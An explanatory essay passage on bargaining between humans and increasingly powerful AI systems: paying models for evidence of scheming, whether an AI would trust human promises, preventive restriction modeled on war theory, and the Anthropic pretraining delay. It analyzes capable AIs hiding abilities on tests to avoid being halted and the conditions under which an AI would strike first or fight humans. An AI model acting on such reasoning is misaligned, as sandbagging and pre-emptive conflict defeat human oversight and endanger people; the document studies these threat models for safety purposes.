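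It is also unclear which AI a deal would bind. Transformer asks whether the other party is a single conversation or every copy of the model at once. Arbel and colleagues describe two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book the same trip to Copenhagen. It is hard to say whether they are partners or rivals. Redwood Research suggests adding a summary of the deal to later prompts, or training the model on documents about it. Evidence of misalignment is the easiest thing to get from a deal, because one cooperative copy can supply it and the developer can check it quickly. A promise not to seize power has little value unless nearly every copy keeps it, and the developer may not find out for years whether they have.

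Paying for confessions could encourage the behavior it is meant to expose. Transformer warns that if a company offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme, keep the evidence and sell it.

Developers have little record of making such deals. In one experiment, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters, and in some versions offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time and that the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who works on model welfare. The experiment is evidence that researchers will keep a small promise to an AI, but not that payment makes an AI more honest. Anthropic has made a larger commitment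 by promising to preserve the weights of its retired models, though it asks for nothing from them in return.

### Why an AI might not believe a human promise

An AI that made a deal today couldn't take the developer to court for breaking it. A promise by the company's present managers might not bind the next ones, or a new owner, and a government could forbid the payment. Redwood Research proposes a foundation that would let the AI rely on trustees instead of the developer. The law could bind the trustees to their purpose to some extent, but nobody designed that law for AI clients, so the proposal also recommends choosing trustees who care about the mission.

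The promise becomes even less reliable the longer the AI has to wait for payment. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a new owner, a bankruptcy or a change in the law will cancel a payment, the chance that it survives ten years is about 60 percent. An immediate donation, or computing that the AI can use immediately, avoids this risk. But the developer can't take back such a payment if it later finds that the AI cheated, so it might pay part at once and hold the rest.

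The AI may also doubt that the offer is real. Researchers often test models in invented situations, and a fake deal would be a good way to make a model confess. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that developers have extensive control over what a model sees and believes. Researchers can already implant some false beliefs by training a model on many invented documents. A model might therefore also distrust its own judgment of the offer.

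Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that a company choose a string of text and never lie to a model when that string is present. The company would normally filter the string out of users' messages so that nobody else could misuse it. It could still deceive models in other tests, but not about which string it had chosen. The post also proposes compensating models for harm they suffer by helping the company, so that they would lose less by believing a false offer.

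A model has to know about such a policy and believe that the company follows it. Forethought argues that if a company adopts one early, years of public discussion will build up, and later models may find it in their training data or online. A company could fake a few documents much more easily than a long public discussion among strangers.

A skeptical AI doesn't need to be certain that an offer is genuine. If humans control everything it sees and believes, its choice will hardly matter, so it can reasonably decide as if they don't. It then has to judge whether faking the evidence for the offer would have been harder than honoring the deal. An AI that does AI research for its developer would be well placed to judge this, because its job requires accurate knowledge of the field.

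The logistics firms gain less if the agent doubts their promises. Under the plan for v = 9, they offered 4 in the first period and 12 afterward. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that they will dismiss it after the first period, which would leave it with its outside option. It will need 6.4 in the first period to stay honest, and the firms' total gain will fall from 8 to 5.6. If it thinks the chance is 50 percent, it will need 10 and the firms will gain only 2. They could avoid most of this loss by depositing the later payments with a trustee the agent had reason to believe.

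## When humans restrict an agent whose power is rising

Exit costs and better terms can keep an agent cooperating as its outside option improves, but humans could also restrict the agent while they are still the stronger side. This would be a preventive restriction, which limits a party now because others expect it to be stronger later. It might be a cap on the agent's computing power, a ban on copying itself, or a decision not to build its successor.

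### Why nobody trusts a rising power's promise

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight anyway. States may have private information about their strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to the settlement. According to Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, Fearon and Robert Powell argued that the inability to commit is a problem when the balance of power is changing. A state that will be stronger next year can promise to keep this year's terms, but nobody can enforce that promise once the state is able to demand better ones.

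To see when the declining side should act early, suppose that humans and an AI either divide a stock of resources each period or fight over it. The winner keeps the whole stock from then on. The AI's chance of winning is q₁ now and q₂ from the next period on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by k. Payoffs are averages per period, measured as shares of the stock.

Once the AI is stronger, it has no reason to offer humans more than they would get by fighting, which is 1 − q₂ − k. Before that, the most it can do is let them have everything for one period. Waiting is therefore worth at most

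(1 − δ) + δ(1 − q₂ − k) = 1 − δ(q₂ + k)

to humans, while fighting now is worth 1 − q₁ − k. Humans do better by acting early if

δ(q₂ + k) > q₁ + k.

Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.7, and k is 0.1. The condition becomes 0.8δ > 0.3, so humans fight now if δ exceeds 0.375. If δ is 0.8, for example, they get 0.7 by fighting now and at most 0.36 by waiting.

The fight leaves the AI with only 0.1 on average. Both sides would do better if the AI took 0.2 in every period and left humans 0.8. But once the AI's chance of winning reached 0.7, fighting would be worth 0.6 to it, so humans can't count on it to keep accepting 0.2.

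Patience makes early action more attractive here, although it helps sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated game. Baliga and Sjöström explain that the loser of a war is permanently eliminated from the game. A patient side gives little weight to the one-time losses from fighting and a lot to the lasting benefit of removing its rival.

The condition assumes that the AI, once stronger, takes everything the two sides save by not fighting. Baliga and Sjöström use a stricter test, in which humans can receive those savings. Under this test, humans in the example act early only if δ is above 0.5, but above 0.5 no division of the resources can prevent fighting.

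### Sudden growth and risky concessions

Peace is easier to maintain when the AI's power rises more slowly. Suppose its chance of winning climbs from 0.2 to 0.7 in five equal steps, one per period. Under the stricter test, the two sides can now avoid a fight when δ = 0.8 by making a series of deals that each give the AI a little more. When δ = 0.95, humans still do better by acting before the first step, because they put more weight on the later periods, when the AI will be stronger. Spreading the same rise over twenty periods would make peace possible at δ = 0.95 too.

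Goldstein gives several reasons to expect AI's power to grow, perhaps in jumps. More data and computing improve models fairly predictably, but some abilities have appeared suddenly. AI systems that help improve AI could also make progress faster and faster. Fast shifts in power are dangerous partly because the declining side has less time to find allies or negotiate. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

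Concessions can also shift power. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's examples, a party's chance of winning a war depends on what it owns. Suppose an AI owns 10 percent of all resources, and its chance of winning is 50 percent plus four-tenths of its share, or 54 percent. War costs each side 10 percent of the total, so the AI would get 44 percent on average by fighting, far more than it owns. Each transfer also raises its chance of winning, so it would stay peaceful only if it owned about 67 percent. Humans would rather fight than let it own more than 64 percent, so no single transfer can secure peace. Small installments might work if the AI can at least commit to peace until the next one arrives.

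Goldstein thinks that humans and AIs would often disagree about things that affect their relative power. Accepting an off-switch makes an AI weaker, while gaining a right to improve itself makes it stronger. Compromise is difficult because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power somewhat. Property rights for AI systems could have the same effect.

The rising side may also attack first because it expects the other side to attack. In the example with q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.7, an AI that humans attack gets a payoff of 0.1. Suppose striking first would raise its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.35, for a payoff of 0.25. With δ = 0.8, waiting is worth 0.64 to the AI if humans leave it alone, even if it gives up everything in the first period. It would therefore strike first if it thought humans were more than about 72 percent likely to attack. Humans who openly discuss restricting AI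 could unintentionally make it think an attack is more likely.

### Halting the next generation

Humans may be able to stop an AI from becoming stronger without fighting it. In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI reach an agreement in the first period. Humans can then keep that agreement in force by halting the transition to a more capable and independent AI. If they let the transition go ahead, the two sides bargain again, and the AI's new strength affects the result. Humans halt the transition if they expect the new agreement to be worse for them than the old one.

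Halting wastes value if some division of resources in the second period would leave one side better off than halting and neither worse off. In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI becomes 50 times as capable, and resources in human hands become more than three times as productive. Suppose the AI's weight on human welfare, α, is 0.8. In the first period, humans get all the resources and a payoff of 0.95. In the second, they could get the same payoff with 30 percent of the resources, and the AI could use the other 70 percent for its own goal. But if the AI no longer needed humans and had all the bargaining power, their payoff would be only about 0.13. Humans therefore halt, and both sides miss out on most of what the new technology could have produced.

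Mohseni repeated the calculation for many combinations of the AI's later independence and bargaining power.

| AI's care for humans (α) | Cases in which humans halt wastefully |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

Wasteful halts are more common when the AI cares moderately than when it doesn't care, because moderate care improves the agreement humans already have and gives them more to lose by letting the AI grow. The percentages depend on the values Mohseni chose, but they show that making an AI somewhat more caring won't necessarily persuade people to let it grow.

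A binding promise would solve the problem. If the AI could commit in the first period to leaving humans 35 percent in the second, humans would receive a payoff of about 0.97 and have no reason to halt. Mohseni proves that with such promises, humans halt only when halting wastes nothing. But the promise has to bind an AI that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. Humans would also have to bargain over its terms, so Mohseni recommends building ways to commit AI while humans can still threaten to halt.

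### Why capable systems would hide what they can do

To halt an AI at the right time, humans need to know how capable it is. But if they plan to halt any highly capable system, those systems have a reason to appear weaker than they are. Suppose that a capable AI gets a payoff of 10 if it is allowed to continue, that hiding its ability reduces its payoff by 2, and that tests detect concealment 30 percent of the time. If it shows its ability, humans halt it and it gets nothing. If it hides its ability, it gets 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 on average. Detection adds no further penalty, because humans would have halted the AI anyway if it had shown its ability.

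Mohseni proves that under these conditions both aligned and misaligned capable systems hide, as long as capable systems aren't too common. An aligned AI may have even more reason to hide, because it also values the good it could do if it continued operating. Concealment is therefore not evidence of bad intentions.

Humans can be much worse off when capable systems hide their abilities. Suppose 20 percent of systems are highly capable. Humans gain 1 by letting a weak system continue, and lose 5 on average by letting a capable one continue, because some capable systems would do great harm. If every system were honest, humans would halt the capable ones and gain an average of 0.8 per system tested. If capable systems hide and tests catch 30 percent of them, the average gain falls to 0.1. At that detection rate, if more than about 22 percent of systems were capable, humans would no longer be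 willing to let every system that looked weak continue.

In this example, tests would have to catch 80 percent of concealment to remove the incentive to hide. Humans could also punish concealment more severely than capability, but with a 30 percent detection rate, the extra penalty would have to reduce the AI's payoff by about 17. Mohseni notes that researchers can already get language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests, and advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

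Humans could instead base restrictions partly on the agent's conduct. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model by Gurantz and Hirsch in which only an unusually aggressive opponent would cross a known line. Crossing it shows that conflict will come eventually, which makes the threat to respond believable. A ban on disabling monitoring software might work this way for AI, unless harmless systems often violated the ban by mistake.

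The logistics firms face the same problem on a smaller scale. If they replaced their agent whenever its estimated outside option passed 8.5, the agent would have a reason to do badly on their tests. A rule that also considered missing stock and unexplained payments would be harder for a dishonest agent to satisfy and less of a threat to an honest one.

### Ways to make war less likely

Goldstein's analysis covers AIs with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to plan strategically. These AIs wouldn't need a government to fight humans, since loosely organized groups of them could fight something like a civil war.

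Such a war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies have often observed limits that both could recognize, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, because each side had similar things to lose. AIs may have no cities or civilians to protect, and their data centers may be in human cities.

Goldstein's main remedy for power shifts is to cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit AI systems' ability to improve AI. In the numerical example with δ = 0.8, humans would have no reason to act early if a cap kept the AI's later chance of winning at or below 0.275. The cap would have to cover every developer that could build a dangerous system, and humans would give up whatever benefits a stronger AI might have brought.

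Better measurement of capabilities, research on how AI systems work inside, and war games could help both sides agree on who would win. Trade would give each side more to lose. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would recognize a border, or letting them take part in democratic institutions. Territory and political influence could work against the cap, because they would also make the AIs stronger.

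### How a rising power could reassure others

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) take the rising power's side of the problem and ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if powerful AI made it easy to do so. They are not sure that AI could give any country such an advantage, but rivals might attack early if they feared that it could.

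A country that spends money to show good intentions doesn't reassure others much if the cost is the same whatever it does later. A country that planned to dominate others would gain even more from avoiding an early attack, so it would be willing to pay too. A better signal is something the country loses only if it breaks its promise. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, where the host could seize or destroy them.

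The loss would have to be very large. In the earlier example, an AI with a 0.7 chance of winning gets 0.6 by fighting and 0.2 by keeping its promise. Fighting would be no better only if it made the AI forfeit at least 0.4, which is twice what the AI gets under the deal. Patell and Guest also point out that a powerful state might take its assets back by force. The holder could partly prevent this by destroying them as soon as it noticed an attack.

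The country could instead make its own aggression impossible, such as by using weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help start one. Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would struggle to confirm that the country had no secret systems without the safeguard. The safeguard would also have to carry over to every later system that the AI helped build.

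Partial reassurance can be enough, though. Suppose the AI promises to take only 0.2, but humans think it might take 0.8 from the next period on. With δ = 0.8, humans do better by waiting if they think the chance of this is below about 21 percent. Patell and Guest likewise expect restraint to be easier to achieve when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would abuse it.

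### Where the comparison with states fails

A state usually can't control whether its rival grows, but humans build the AIs whose power worries them. Declining to train a new model can also be much less destructive than a war. In the numerical example, if acting early reduced neither side's payoff, the δ above which humans would do so would fall from 0.375 to 0.25. Restriction is therefore more tempting than preventive war.

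It is also less clear who would be making the promise. Patell and Guest worry that a country's intentions may change when its leaders do, or when it becomes very powerful. With AI, the system that makes a promise today may not exist when its successor is strong enough to break it. Developers can try to train the successor to honor the promise, which no state can do to a rival's future government. But they could also train it to give up the benefits it is owed in return, so an AI has its own reason to distrust the arrangement.

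Humans don't act as one party either. A government that decides on a preventive attack can carry it out itself, but a company that halts its own research can't stop its competitors, so it may give up its lead without preventing the shift in power.

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The stated aims were to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees away from work that advances the frontier, and its existing models remain available. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

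*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei also proposed a 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successor. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improvement among Amodei's proposed principles for legislation. Such legislation could bind other companies too.

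The delay is a mild preventive restriction, because it limits a model that doesn't exist yet and takes nothing away from models already in use. Amodei's reasons concern security and alignment in general, not a fear that a particular model will demand better terms. But they fit Mohseni's view that people should make AI more trustworthy while they still have leverage.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But such a delay may hardly change when the first dangerous system appears, because other developers can keep training. Spreading a rise in AI's power over four times as many periods, as in the earlier example, would probably require most leading developers to slow down together.

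### Does restriction drive the agent away?

One objection is that restricting an agent makes staying less valuable, so it leaves sooner. Suppose the logistics firms limit their agent's computing, which lowers its payoff from staying from 10 to 8. With δ = 0.8 and an outside option worth v, the agent stays honest only if its payoff from staying is at least 3.2 + 0.8v. The highest v at which it stays honest therefore falls from 8.5 to 6. An agent with an outside option of 7 would have cooperated without the restriction but now does better by betraying the firms.

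But a restriction can also hold down the agent's outside option, v. If the same limit on computing kept v at 5 by preventing the agent from learning skills that other employers would pay for, the agent would stay honest even at a payoff of 8. When δ is 0.8, a restriction that reduces the agent's payoff by 1 has to lower v by at least 1.25 to avoid making betrayal more attractive.

Both arguments can be right, depending on what the firms restrict. Refusing the agent its own payment account lowers v without making its present work less rewarding. Limiting the stock it controls reduces what it could steal. If betrayal brought in 12 instead of 16, an agent with a payoff of 8 would stay honest until v passed 7, instead of 6. The firms could also skip an upgrade that would raise v from 7 to 9 but add nothing to the agent's payoff inside the arrangement. If that payoff is 10 and betrayal brings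 in 16, staying is worth 50, while betrayal is worth 44 without the upgrade and 52 with it.

The agent may also be able to escape a restriction by leaving before it takes effect. Suppose the firms announce that from the next period the agent's payoff will be 8 and its outside option will be 5. If it leaves now, it can still get 7 per period elsewhere. Staying is worth 10 + 4 × 8 = 42 and betraying the firms now is worth 16 + 4 × 7 = 44, so the agent leaves. If the restriction took effect at once, staying would be worth 40 and betrayal 36, so the agent would stay.

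Surprise restrictions would avoid that problem, but they would also lead the agent to distrust the firms' other promises. The firms would do better to agree on the restriction at the start, when v is still 2. Betrayal at that point would be worth only about 40 to the agent, even if its outside income would rise to 7 after one period on its own, while staying and accepting the restriction would be worth 42.
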